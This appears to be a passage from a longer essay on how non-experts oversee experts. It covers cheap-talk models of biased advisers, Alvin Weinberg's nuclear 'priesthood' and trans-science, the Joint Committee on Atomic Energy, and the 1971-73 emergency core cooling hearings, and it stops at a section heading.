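Weber's collegiate bodies were meant to make experts check one another, but whether this works depends on what the experts want as well as what they know. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) describe a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn about a question with one dimension, such as the length of an interval. She always gains from consulting both rather than one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

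Two engineers who have each tested the reactor themselves are independent in Goldman's sense, but if both favour long intervals, they may be no more use to the overseer than one. If one favours short intervals, he has a reason to object when his colleague exaggerates. A single round of opposed advice does not reveal the whole truth, but Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate, with a chance to rebut, can. Proposals to have two AI systems argue before a human judge rest on a similar hope.

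An expert with an opposing bias may also help as a go-between. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the junior's reports, which makes it easier for the junior to be honest. For some levels of disagreement, the minister then does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

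Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when a question has more than one dimension, two experts can reveal everything, however large their conflict with the decision-maker. Suppose the overseer has to set both the inspection interval and the number of backup pumps. One expert wants longer intervals, and the other, who works for a pump manufacturer, wants more pumps. Neither is biased about the other's subject, so the overseer can ask the first about pumps and the second about intervals. The first expert cannot change the interval by lying about pumps, so he has no reason to lie, however strongly he feels about intervals.

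Most experts will have some bias about both intervals and pumps. With squared losses, the overseer can still ask each expert about the combination of the two on which his interests agree with hers. This works in two dimensions only if both experts know the truth, she knows the directions of their biases, and those directions do not lie along the same line. Two experts who disagree with her only about intervals, one wanting them longer and the other shorter, fail the last condition. They will both be honest about pumps, but on intervals she still faces Krishna and Morgan's one-dimensional problem. The method also assumes that the experts do not collude and that the possible answers have no upper or lower bound. If there are bounds, a lie can produce two reports that cannot both be true, and she then has to decide whom to disbelieve.

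*An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's idea in the laboratory, with two possible values for each of two dimensions. Decision-makers got more information from two advisers than from one, but the amount depended on whether an adviser shared their interests on a given dimension and on how many messages the advisers could send.

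Real oversight nearly always involves several dimensions, so the one-dimensional model probably makes the overseer's position look worse than it is. To benefit from the additional dimensions, however, she needs other experts whose interests differ from those of her first expert, and she may not find any if a single profession trains and employs everyone who understands the subject.

### Where the assumptions fail

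An overseer seldom knows an expert's bias. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.3 and a 90 per cent chance that it is 0.05. Her expected loss from delegation is then 0.01125, four and a half times what it was when she was sure the bias was 0.05, and learning the subject is worth that much more. But she would still rather delegate than decide without his knowledge until she is about 92 per cent sure that he has the larger bias, so suspicion alone does little to protect an overseer who has no other source of knowledge.

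Crawford and Sobel's expert also gets his knowledge without spending time or money. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studies an expert who has to spend one or the other, and finds that he passes on everything he learns but learns less. An overseer who opened this expert's files would find nothing new, because the expert never ran the missing tests. When experts choose what to study, the overseer may have a reason to keep the decision rather than delegate it. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019), an expert with delegated authority finds out only what is best for him, while one who has to persuade the decision-maker may look for information that is useful to both of them.

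An expert's concern for his reputation can help or hurt the overseer. If he expects to advise her for years, he has a reason not to be caught exaggerating. But he may also keep quiet about a real danger for fear of looking foolish. Suppose that 5 per cent of reactors have a certain fault and that his test for it is right 80 per cent of the time. If the test finds the fault, there is only a 17 per cent chance that the reactor has it. Even an expert with no bias about reactors will not mention the result if he mainly wants to be proved right, so the overseer will never hear of a risk she would have wanted to investigate.

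The model also gives the overseer no way to check the expert's advice later. This makes it too pessimistic about routine matters, where she can compare his advice with what happened, but more accurate about rare accidents. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) uses a laboratory game in which a manager and a worker want the same thing in three possible situations and opposite things in a fourth. If oversight is like this game and the fourth situation is rare, an expert can earn the overseer's trust over years of ordinary cases, but the overseer will have learned nothing from them about what he will do in an emergency.

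Experts often have to support their advice with evidence. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models, an expert who wants long intervals will show any results that support them. An overseer who sees no results will then assume they were bad, which gives an expert with middling results a reason to show them too. In the simplest case, this continues until the expert has disclosed everything, and the overseer can make the right decision herself without giving up any authority.

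But an overseer can use a test report as evidence only if she can understand it. The overseer in Crawford and Sobel's model cannot check a claim, whereas a real one might learn enough to follow a report without being able to run the test. That much training could be worth far more than the 0.0025 she would save by mastering the subject after delegating. She would also need to know which tests the expert had run, because otherwise he could hide a bad result by saying he had no data.

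## Weinberg's nuclear priesthood

The overseer in these models has to protect herself from an expert whose aims differ from hers. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg was more worried that a world with thousands of reactors would have too few good experts, or would not keep them long enough. He had helped design early reactors in Chicago during the Second World War and became director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1955, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Alvin Weinberg*.

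### The bargain of 1972

In July 1972 Weinberg published "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy" in *Science*. He wrote that nuclear people had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. In return they asked for "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to, as he put it in a speech that year (quoted on the blog Nuclear Green, 2010). Operators would have to be careful all the time, and somebody would have to look after plutonium, which takes 24,000 years to decay by half.

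Weinberg took nuclear weapons as his precedent. He thought they had already produced a "military priesthood" that keeps them ready for war and prevents their accidental use. He expected peaceful nuclear energy to make similar demands on society, possibly for longer. He thought the energy justified these demands, but he also wrote that nuclear people could not make that choice for everyone else.

HuffPost's *Embracing Nuclear Power Like a Religion* credits Weinberg with coining the term "nuclear priesthood" and adds that the Oak Ridge website does the same. The *Science* article is poor evidence for this, because the priesthood it describes guards weapons, not power stations. Ralph Lapp, another physicist, had also made the comparison earlier in *The New Priesthood*, his 1965 book about the scientific elite. Weinberg made the idea well known in nuclear energy, but it is unclear whether he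 coined the term.

### From priesthood to cadre

Weinberg later called the people he had in mind a "cadre". The Institute for Energy Analysis' *Condensed Workshop Proceedings* (1977) record him telling a workshop in Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in December 1976 that this idea had provoked a more violent reaction than anything else he had proposed. He said it had been a mistake to describe the cadre as a government body. He cared about continuity and dedication, and his favourite example was the Dutch dikes, which the same kind of people had maintained for a thousand years. He had heard in Holland that the jobs tended to be hereditary.

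Weinberg based his case for a cadre partly on how many meltdowns to expect. *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* (1977) starts from the best-known estimate of the time, a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per reactor per year. The operator of a single reactor could accept that risk. But if the United States had 1,000 breeders, it could expect a meltdown every 20 years, and a world with 10,000 could expect one every two years. Weinberg thought the public would not tolerate such frequent meltdowns, wherever they happened. Better engineering might reduce the risk to one in a million, or one meltdown per century worldwide, but he did not want to rely on engineering alone.

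Weinberg therefore wanted to confine American breeder reactors to about 100 permanent sites, with roughly ten reactors at each. The specialised organisations running them would have to last as long as the reactors were radioactive. The sites would have wartime levels of security, which would limit the loss of freedom to about 5,000 square miles and perhaps 200,000 people. Weinberg had seen at Oak Ridge and similar places that isolation gave the staff a sense of commitment. Isolation would also give outsiders less chance to see what the staff were doing.

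Weinberg thought much milder measures would be enough for the existing type of reactor, which would eventually run short of cheap uranium. He calculated an average of one meltdown in the United States over the whole period, which leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of none, but he thought better technology would probably prevent any. In March 1979, when the country had about 70 large reactors, the core of one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

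That summer, in *Nuclear Energy*, Weinberg accepted that experts might have underestimated the risk of such accidents because they had not allowed enough for human error. He concluded that utilities should train reactor operators "as an elite" and pay them accordingly. A nuclear plant superintendent earned about $40,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 for a transatlantic Boeing 747 pilot. Weinberg also wanted large sites because their staff would remember earlier mishaps. Of the 41 utilities with nuclear plants, 27 had only one reactor.

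Weinberg was much vaguer about who would choose these people and who could dismiss them. He assumed the operating organisations would fill vacancies from the many candidates at a large site. He couldn't decide whether those organisations should be public or private, because a public one might care more about safety but seemed to him harder to regulate. If they were private, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would police them. His 1977 plan also had international inspectors living at the sites, but mainly to catch anyone diverting material for bombs.

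Roger LeGassie, an official at the federal energy research agency, asked at the workshop whether reactor operators should become a profession like doctors or airline pilots. Professional status would at least have given someone outside the plant a say in who was qualified.

Weinberg and his colleagues limited workshop invitations to people who agreed that nuclear energy could be acceptable under some circumstances, and Weinberg admitted that this had probably kept some people away. One official who attended called himself basically a layman and said he was willing to take a "leap of faith" and rely on the scientists. The requirement concerned agreement rather than knowledge, so it excluded even experts if they rejected nuclear power altogether.

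The meeting could reasonably choose its topic, and some critics took part. Dean Abrahamson of the University of Minnesota called it a "council of elders" of the nuclear establishment and questioned whether he should be there. He recalled an earlier meeting at which staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had treated citizens as passive clients. He said the agencies had resisted public discussion of one hazard after another. Kenneth Davis of the engineering firm Bechtel disagreed, saying nuclear researchers had worked on safety from the earliest days. Both could be right, since researchers can work on a hazard without wanting to discuss it in public.

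### Questions that science cannot answer

In *Science and Trans-Science*, another 1972 article, Weinberg gave outsiders a larger role. He called a question of fact trans-scientific if it can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer it.

One of his examples was the effect of very small doses of radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the annual limit that standard-setters then considered acceptable, would raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. An experimenter would need about eight billion mice to detect that increase with 95 per cent confidence. The risk of rare accidents is similarly hard to measure. Directly measuring a risk of one in ten million per reactor per year would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

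Weinberg's trans-scientific questions also included what a particular person will do, which he thought could never be predicted reliably, and how to choose between scientific projects, which depends on values. The physicist Harvey Brooks replied in the same journal, in a letter also called *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet.

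The difference matters because the terms of a dispute can change. Weinberg pointed out that reactor builders had cut radioactive emissions to a hundredth of the original limit or less. The reduction brought the dose much closer to zero, where everyone agrees there is no danger, but it did not establish what a small dose does.

Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever science could settle. Trans-scientific questions, which science could not settle, would go to formal hearings in which each side could question the other's witnesses, and politicians would decide questions of value. He thought the public had a right to take part because these decisions affected everyone and scientists had no monopoly on wisdom about them. He used the same proverb as Weber, about the pinching shoe, but took it to mean that the wearer could teach the shoemaker something.

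Weinberg also thought outsiders made experts more honest about the limits of what they knew. He complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses of radiation had been willing to say that nobody could settle the question. He thought such honesty was hard for a scientist "with a position or status to maintain".

Weinberg's evidence that public debate improved safety was a comparison of American and Soviet reactors. American reactors had strong containment shells, while Soviet pressurised water reactors, built with little public discussion, had none until shortly before he wrote. Weinberg gave public participation some of the credit but noted that an influential committee of American experts could also explain the difference. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and expert overseers may have achieved most of the improvement without the public.

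Weinberg thought public debate on purely scientific questions mostly caused confusion. His example was the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown, which were then the subject of public hearings. He regarded their reliability as a scientific question and feared that political pressure would force a decision before the experts had finished their work. But he also wrote that experts often disagree about where science ends, so somebody has to decide which questions the public may help to answer. Outsiders who can't check an expert's claim usually can't check whether it is purely scientific either, so experts can exclude them from a question that in fact involves a judgement about risk.

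The hearings were unequal contests. Harold Green, a law professor, argued that the public's representatives usually knew less than the company applying for a licence, and that the AEC's staff took the company's side. Weinberg answered that the staff examined every application thoroughly and that many companies found the reviews painfully slow. This shows that the staff were not careless, but even after months of thorough review they could still have sided with the company against its opponents at the hearing.

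### Could the public control a cadre?

Weinberg's two ideas are compatible if the public decides whether to have reactors and how much risk to accept, and the cadre then runs the reactors. Airline passengers similarly decide whether to fly without wanting to help fly the plane.

But people inside the plant make many of the judgements about risk. Weinberg counted engineering as partly trans-scientific, because engineers have to make decisions before they have all the data. An operator who sees an odd reading may have to choose between shutting down a reactor at great expense and running it for another day. The public cannot vote on that decision. It can set rules beforehand and look at the records afterwards, but Weinberg says very little in his plans for the cadre about how outsiders would do so.

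Weinberg also wrote that society could hardly abandon a nuclear system once it had started one. Voters could still replace particular operators, but they would always need trained people to look after the reactors and the waste, which would make the cadre as a whole indispensable in Michels' sense.

The economist Allen Kneese objected to the bargain itself in "The Faustian Bargain" (1973). The AEC and others were weighing the costs and benefits of nuclear power, but Kneese thought this method could not decide the most important question. The burden of guarding the materials would last practically forever and fall on people who had no say. He also warned that the benefits of nuclear power could seem more real than its hazards because they were easier to express in numbers. He considered the choice a moral one that only representative government could legitimately make.

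Weinberg's later articles contain two replies, whether or not he had Kneese in mind. In 1977 Weinberg argued that losing nuclear energy would burden later generations more than managing it would. This may be true, but Kneese wanted elected representatives to make that kind of judgement. The other reply was a factual claim, made in 1979, that after about 1,000 years the waste would be no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. Weinberg mentioned natural reactors in Gabon, where the plutonium and many of the other products had stayed in place for almost two billion years. If he was right, buried waste needs far less guarding than Kneese feared, and the cadre's main work is to run reactors safely.

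People often confuse Weinberg's priesthood with another one, which was meant to guard nuclear waste. In 1984 the semiotician Thomas Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood" in a report that Battelle Memorial Institute prepared for the US Department of Energy. According to HuffPost, its members would have passed on the location of waste sites through legend and ritual. In Sebeok's plan, only they would have known the real reason to keep away, and everyone else would have relied on something like superstition. Weinberg wanted nearly the opposite for people living near reactors. He proposed teaching everyone within five miles about radiation and suggested a radiation detector for every household.

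The political scientist Robert Dahl made a more general case against rule by experts in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued against guardianship, Plato's idea that a specially qualified minority should govern. He said such rulers would need sound moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that learning about missiles does not improve anyone's moral judgement. Decisions about nuclear strategy also require weighing one risk against another. An expert may be able to say that one policy makes war less likely but would lead to a worse war if it failed, yet whether to accept that trade-off is not a technical question.

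Weinberg had already conceded much of this. His article on trans-science ends with a warning from the political theorist Harold Laski that experts' judgements often contain values with no special validity. Seven years later Weinberg admitted that he could not say how much extra people should pay for solar power to avoid the radioactivity of nuclear power. Dahl's argument is therefore a serious objection to an expert who decides, out of public view, how safe a plant should be, but it has little force against one who only runs the plant by rules that other people have set.

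A safer reactor may be a better solution than either a cadre or public debate. The blog Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which Oak Ridge developed under Weinberg, was safe enough to make the bargain unnecessary. This is an advocate's claim about a design that no utility had used on a commercial scale. But the general point is sound, because a reactor that tolerates more mistakes needs fewer exceptional people. Weinberg himself asked in 1979 whether engineers should start over and design a reactor less likely to melt.

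### How Weinberg lost his laboratory

Weinberg lost his post at Oak Ridge in 1973. He wrote in his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), that he was fired, though some biographical sketches say only that he retired. He had fallen out with the AEC's leaders over reactor safety and over his support for the molten-salt reactor, since they had chosen a breeder cooled by liquid sodium instead. According to Weinberg, Chet Holifield, a senior congressman on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy.

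This is mainly one man's account, and the AEC may have had ordinary reasons to replace a director who opposed its main programme. But lack of knowledge cannot explain Weinberg's removal. He had co-written the first comprehensive text on reactor theory, as the National Academy of Sciences (2024) notes, and he shared a patent on the first light-water reactor. Holifield, who had sold men's clothing before he entered Congress, had influence over the laboratory's budget, and Weinberg's expertise did not protect him. Like Weber's officials, Weinberg was easy to replace as an individual, even though the country needed reactor physicists as a group.

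Soon after losing control of the laboratory, Weinberg ran an energy research office for the federal government, then returned to the Institute for Energy Analysis, which he had founded in Oak Ridge. The institute's study of an acceptable nuclear future had government funding, so officials were still willing to pay for his opinions.

A reactor operator with doubts about safety would probably have found it harder to start again, and Weinberg's plan could have made this worse. In 1979 an engineer who fell out with one utility could look for work at 40 others with nuclear plants. If a few large organisations had run every reactor, on isolated sites where staff lived and worked, anyone who contradicted an employer would have had fewer places to go.

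## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977

Chet Holifield, the congressman who told Weinberg that it might be time to leave nuclear energy, had been on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy since it began in 1946. The committee had 18 members, nine from each house of Congress, and oversaw both atomic weapons and civilian nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1977. Its members were politicians rather than physicists, but they learned enough to direct the people who ran the atomic programme, and then kept nearly everyone else in Congress out of the subject.

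### A small committee for a secret subject

During the Second World War, officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb in the budgets of several agencies. Four committee chairmen in Congress knew what the money was for and approved the requests. Allen Rosenthal and Harold Green, the law professor who later criticised the AEC's safety hearings, thought this arrangement might have been the model for the joint committee. The Congressional Research Service based much of its account on their 1961 study of the committee.

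After the war, the War Department wanted a powerful atomic commission that even the president could hardly dismiss. Brien McMahon, then a first-term senator, instead proposed civilian commissioners whom the president could remove and a joint congressional committee to oversee them. The House passed his bill by 256 votes to 79 in July 1946. Members of both houses said little about the joint committee because they were more worried about the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Clare Boothe Luce, a Republican from Connecticut, described members as torn between distaste for the AEC's vast powers and fear for national security without it. Congress seems to have wanted a strong committee mainly to control the AEC, not to keep other legislators out.

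The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed". It also required every bill dealing mainly with atomic energy to go only to that committee. The Joint Committee is the only permanent joint committee in modern times to have had the power to report legislation. Members did not have to give up a seat on another committee to join, and they could serve indefinitely. Five of the original 18 were still members in 1959.

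A separate law of 1946 limited most committees to four professional and six clerical staff. The joint committee could hire anyone it considered necessary, at whatever salary it chose, and usually had about 20 employees. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees of its own, and its contractors had about 135,000 (J. Samuel Walker, *Containing the Atom*, 1992). The committee could also get plenty of expert help by calling on the AEC's staff and facilities, but that help came from the people it was supposed to be checking.

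Congress strengthened the committee several times:

| Year | Added power |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Up to three of its senators sat with the Senate Appropriations Committee on the atomic energy budget |
| 1951 | The AEC had to put any plan to share restricted data with another country before the committee for 30 days |
| 1954 | The Defense Department had to keep the committee informed about its atomic work, and every other agency had to answer its requests |
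| 1954 | The committee could classify information that originated with it |
| 1954 to 1963 | The AEC came to need the committee's authorising bills, at first for new construction and eventually for everything it did |

The 30-day wait was an early form of legislative veto, which let Congress block an executive decision without passing a law. Congress later extended the veto to other decisions, including some about secrecy and long-term electricity contracts. Often the threat of a veto was enough, and Congress didn't have to use it. The Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, after the joint committee had ceased to exist. The committee could also classify its own information, and so decide which of it other committees could see.

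When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, each normally sends members to a conference committee to agree on one text. For atomic energy bills, both groups came from the joint committee. Conferences were rare because the committee had usually given both houses the same bill. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed one. The arrangement was efficient, but two separate committees might have disagreed and given other legislators a choice. With a single committee, those legislators could accept its bill or try to rewrite it without help.

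### Politicians who learned the subject

For its first three years the committee did little with its powers. From late 1949 it began pressing the AEC to expand its programmes, and by the end of the 1950s it was helping to make the AEC's policy. The law had hardly changed between 1946 and 1950, so the members first gained what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, rather than formal authority. By late 1949 they and their staff had had three years to learn, and the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test that August had given them a new reason to act.

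One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from hostile admirals. Lewis Strauss, who became AEC chairman in 1953, kept some information from the committee because he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the fight against him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee's senators approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the AEC. McCone then sided with the committee even against the president's budget policy.

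The committee's members had the staff, long service and right to information that Weber recommended, unlike the poorly informed parliament he thought officials preferred. But Green and Rosenthal found that few other members of Congress knew much about atomic energy or took a strong interest in it. When the committee was united, Congress almost always followed it. Walker quotes two observers who wrote of the early years that "the Joint Committee was Congress as far as atomic-energy matters were concerned".

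The House Appropriations Committee was the main exception to other committees' deference. It regarded the joint committee as an "irresponsible newcomer" and often attacked the AEC's budget. In one of these fights, the joint committee had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise that suited the AEC. The appropriators had no special training in reactor physics, but they controlled money. Their example suggests that other committees deferred at least partly because they had no legal power to do anything else.

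### How close the committee was to the AEC

For years, Symington knew little about the atomic stockpile. The military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where American atomic weapons were overseas. He learned where they were and how the Pentagon bought them only after he got himself onto the joint committee in 1971.

According to a newspaper account that the Congressional Research Service quotes, Symington was shocked to find that the committee's staff seemed closely allied with Navy officers who wanted more nuclear submarines. He was particularly unhappy about the influence of Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear ships and submarines cost billions of dollars.

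Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican and former AEC lawyer, raised a related worry in 1960. He told the House that the committee and the AEC had only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which of them decided what. He wanted a law to settle the question, rather than leaving it to personalities and custom. His complaint is more convincing because he did not oppose the committee. A committee that has helped make a decision is also poorly placed to criticise it later.

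People also moved between the committee and the AEC. *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a hostile history in the trade magazine *POWER*, describes how James Ramey left the AEC's Chicago office for the committee's top staff job in 1956. He returned to the AEC as a commissioner in the 1960s and became one of its most powerful members.

The committee often told the AEC what to do, so it was not captured in the ordinary sense, but both wanted more nuclear power. POWER notes that when committee members were angry with the AEC, they generally thought it was moving too slowly. Some also had local reasons to support the agency. Of the nine senators on the committee in 1959-60, four came from New Mexico, Tennessee, Washington and Idaho, which all had major AEC installations. Congress was therefore much like the decision-maker in Krishna and Morgan's model who consults two experts with the same bias and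 gains nothing from hearing the second.

### Radiation and warm water

The first critics to get results needed little knowledge of reactor design. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory in California. From 1969 they argued in articles, books and licensing hearings that the low levels of radioactivity emitted by normally operating reactors increased the risk of cancer and genetic defects. In 1971 the AEC proposed stricter limits on these emissions.

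*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), the online copy of a chapter written soon after these disputes, says the critics' popular books were slightly hysterical in tone but basically correct on the facts. The AEC could tighten its limits without conceding that the critics were right because, as Weinberg had pointed out, nobody could measure the effect of such low doses directly.

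Environmental groups also complained that power plants were heating lakes and rivers. Nuclear plants needed about 50 per cent more cooling water than coal or oil plants of the same size. In 1971 utilities began spending millions of dollars on cooling ponds and towers.

Many opponents of nuclear plants feared a catastrophic accident most, but until 1971 they had no respectable technical basis for predicting one. They had a legal right to a licensing hearing, but they had to use it to argue about other things. This is some of the best evidence in the committee's history that expertise kept outsiders out.

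### The emergency cooling dispute

A reactor core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive contents keep decaying. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core again within a minute or so, before the fuel overheats. Otherwise the core may melt through its steel vessel.

Late in 1970, engineers at the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. Escaping steam carried the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail, but computer programs had wrongly predicted that the water would cool the model, and designers were relying on the same kind of program for full-sized reactors.

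The AEC secretly briefed the joint committee on the problem on 3 May 1971, before the public learned of it. Officials returned ten days later to ask for more money for safety research. In June, after only a few weeks' work, an AEC task force proposed interim standards for emergency cooling that every reactor running or waiting for a licence could meet. The commissioners adopted them before the end of the month.

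That spring Dan Ford, a recent economics graduate working at Harvard, saw a notice in the *Federal Register* about a new reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. The public had 30 days to ask for a hearing. He took the case to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, and they filed a petition hours before the deadline. While preparing for the hearing, they heard about the Idaho tests from a citizens' group in Chicago. National television news covered their July report the evening it came out.

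Criticising the new standards was harder than publicising a failed test. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who became the group's technical expert, later admitted that he was unsure of some basic differences between the two main types of reactor when the group wrote the July report. But he knew the physics, and he needed only to find a weak point in the AEC's argument, not to master everything the agency knew.

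By October the group had found that the AEC's calculations assumed the core would keep its shape during an accident. In experiments at Oak Ridge, however, fuel rods had swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted maximum. Kendall calculated that about 85 per cent of the rods might swell enough to block 70 to 100 per cent of a cooling channel. In November he took his work to Oak Ridge and asked whether he was using the data properly. A senior manager there reported to the AEC that Kendall was, within the limits of the data's accuracy.

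Kendall needed about half a year to produce criticism that specialists took seriously. He was an unusual outsider, a physics professor who had advised the Defense Department for years, and most citizens' groups could not have called on anyone like him. Still, half a year was short compared with the quarter of a century the AEC had spent on reactors.

### What came out at the hearings

In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point 2 reactor, near New York City, told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim standards. To avoid fighting over them at every new plant, the AEC held national hearings from January 1972 into 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The transcript ran to 20,000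 pages. Ford and Kendall describe the hearings as the first at which the public could investigate how the AEC made its safety policy.

The AEC still had most of the advantages. Its own employees sat on the hearing board, and it would not let the citizens' groups subpoena documents or witnesses. Industry lawyers also tried to exclude Ford because he had never studied physics at college. One board member called him an "instant expert", but the board provisionally let him question witnesses. When he testified that August, the board restricted him to the parts of the written evidence he had drafted himself.

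Documents did much to offset these restrictions. The AEC had declassified the civilian reactor programme long before, so many technical reports were public, though hard to find. It released its internal memos on emergency cooling only after the citizens' groups threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The groups also received papers by post in unmarked envelopes.

The memos showed that some of the AEC's own specialists had opposed the standards before it adopted them. Morris Rosen, who headed one of the branches that assessed reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar had warned on 1 June 1971 that the computer programs were not reliable enough to base licensing on. At the hearings Colmar called the standards "a triumph of hope over reason". Norman Lauben, a member of the task force, admitted that a 20 per cent change in one variable might leave an approved system unable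 to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that a change of that size was within the uncertainty of measurement. The chairman of the task force defended the standards, but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, then read out the names of 28 people in the AEC and its laboratories who he said shared his doubts. The list showed that the AEC had given the public a misleading impression of agreement among its experts. It did not prove that the standards were unsafe because, as Goldman's argument implies, colleagues who talk to one another are not 28 independent witnesses.

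Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, did the most damage to the official case because he could not explain the standards he was defending. Ford, an economist, asked him whether a heat-transfer formula in the standards applied to steady or rapidly changing conditions. The difference mattered because conditions change fast in an accident. Shaw could not say, and he could not name a document he had consulted for his written testimony. He was probably more interested in the breeder reactor than in the safety of ordinary ones.

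Some insiders suffered professionally for disagreeing. Rosen lost his position in January 1972 and was given an advisory one. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research at the Idaho station, testified that Shaw's office had inhibited free discussion in its reports. His employer later moved him to another job but denied that this was a reprisal. Kendall told the hearing that the trouble with the Oak Ridge specialists was "that they are not heard", not that they were ignorant.

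The AEC had already made the kind of hasty decision on emergency cooling that Weinberg feared would come from public debate. It did so in June 1971, when delays were costing utilities millions of dollars a month. The hearings gave the experts a chance to object. Weinberg told his staff to testify without reservation, and he complained to the AEC's chairman that the agency had not involved the laboratories enough in drawing up the standards.

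The critics were heard, but they did not control the result. In the autumn of 1972, before the hearings ended, the AEC told its local boards to set the cooling issue aside and proceed with licensing 17 plants. The final standards the commissioners issued in December 1973 were only slightly stricter. Kendall had dismissed the changes as largely cosmetic when the AEC's staff first proposed them.

### How Congress took the subject back

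The joint committee had begun to divide before the hearings ended. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, a committee member, proposed taking reactor safety research away from Shaw. Baker's colleagues refused, and the committee's senior members defended Shaw then and later. A year later Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who had just become chairman of the AEC, made the change anyway and soon obtained Shaw's resignation. Some committee members resented her for not consulting them, but newer members supported her.

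In 1974 Congress split up the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another new agency took over energy research and development. That October the House gave its Interior Committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear programmes, so the joint committee was no longer the only committee overseeing them.

Two years later Common Cause, a group that campaigned for more open government, published a 38-page report, *Stacking the Deck*, that called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In January 1977 the Democratic majority in the House stripped the committee of its power. A newspaper report at the time explained the vote as an attempt by liberals to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to health, the environment and the spread of weapons. Many who voted to end the committee's control over nuclear policy therefore wanted to change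 the policy itself, as well as how it was made.

Both houses of Congress agreed on a bill to abolish the committee on 5 August 1977, and it became law on 20 September. *Public Law 95-110* (U.S. Congress, 1977) gave the ordinary committees that dealt with nuclear matters the joint committee's right to be "fully and currently informed". It also gave them the joint committee's files, with duplicates where more than one committee had a claim.

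### Expert quarrels or new places to argue

According to Powell's description, Brian Balogh's *Chain Reaction* (1991) uses the AEC's internal memos to explain how experts gained political influence after the war and why they lost much of it in the 1970s. Balogh considers quarrels among experts an important part of this history because they drew in the public. The cooling dispute fits his account well, because Kendall's argument depended on Oak Ridge data and the most damaging witnesses worked for the AEC or its contractors.

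Experts had been disagreeing for years. The AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety had been asking for better research since 1966, and Colmar had noticed problems with emergency cooling by February 1970. Outsiders heard little of this until Ford's group raised it in the licensing process.

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) starts from the change in public opinion. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be almost free, and twenty years later they were just as sure that it was dangerous. In a passage reproduced in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones argue that policy can reverse dramatically when an issue moves to a new venue, such as another committee or a court. Interests that do not support the industry can then influence decisions that a small group of insiders once controlled.

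This helps explain why the joint committee's loss of jurisdiction mattered. It also fits the cooling dispute, which the critics took first to a licensing board and later to the press and a state legislature. But citizens' groups had taken part in licensing hearings before 1971 without being able to make a good case about accidents. A new venue helped them only once they had experts and evidence to bring to it, so a full account requires both Balogh's explanation and that of Baumgartner and Jones.

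Neither account rules out a simple change of opinion. By the mid-1970s, more members of Congress were worried about nuclear waste and other countries building bombs. They might have voted to abolish a committee so closely tied to the industry even if nobody had ever questioned an AEC witness.

### Why the committee stayed closed for so long

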